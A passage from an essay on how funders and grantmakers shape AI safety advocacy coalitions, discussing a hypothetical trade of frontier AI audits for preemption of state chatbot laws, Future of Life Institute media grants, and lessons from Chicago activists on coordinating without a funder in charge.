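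Congress then offers strong audits of frontier AI in exchange for overriding state chatbot laws. The frontier groups want to accept and the children's group wants to refuse. If the grantmaker stays out, its grantees will lobby against each other. If it asks the children's group to keep quiet, it will have made the coalition's choice in private and given critics good evidence that donors run the movement. The specialised groups have only postponed the choice between a broad and a narrow strategy, and a programme officer may now make it.

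The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and gives grants. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the institute has funded 30 projects to make videos and other content on AI safety, and that it planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. Its choice of projects affects whether the public hears mainly about superintelligence or about other harms, even if each creator works independently.

Chicago's activists show that specialised groups can coordinate without a funder in charge. Their lawyers met regularly, and the organisations lent each other members and expertise for particular events. AI groups could do the same by sharing drafts of bills and warning each other before accepting a deal. They would need enough money of their own to be free to disagree, as the League had from its monthly pledges.

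Having several independent funders would reduce each one's power, but they might also support rival strategies and leave nobody able to settle a dispute. Funders could at least promise in writing not to cut a group's grant for opposing another grantee's bill. That promise would be tested if, for example, a children's group refused a deal on preemption.
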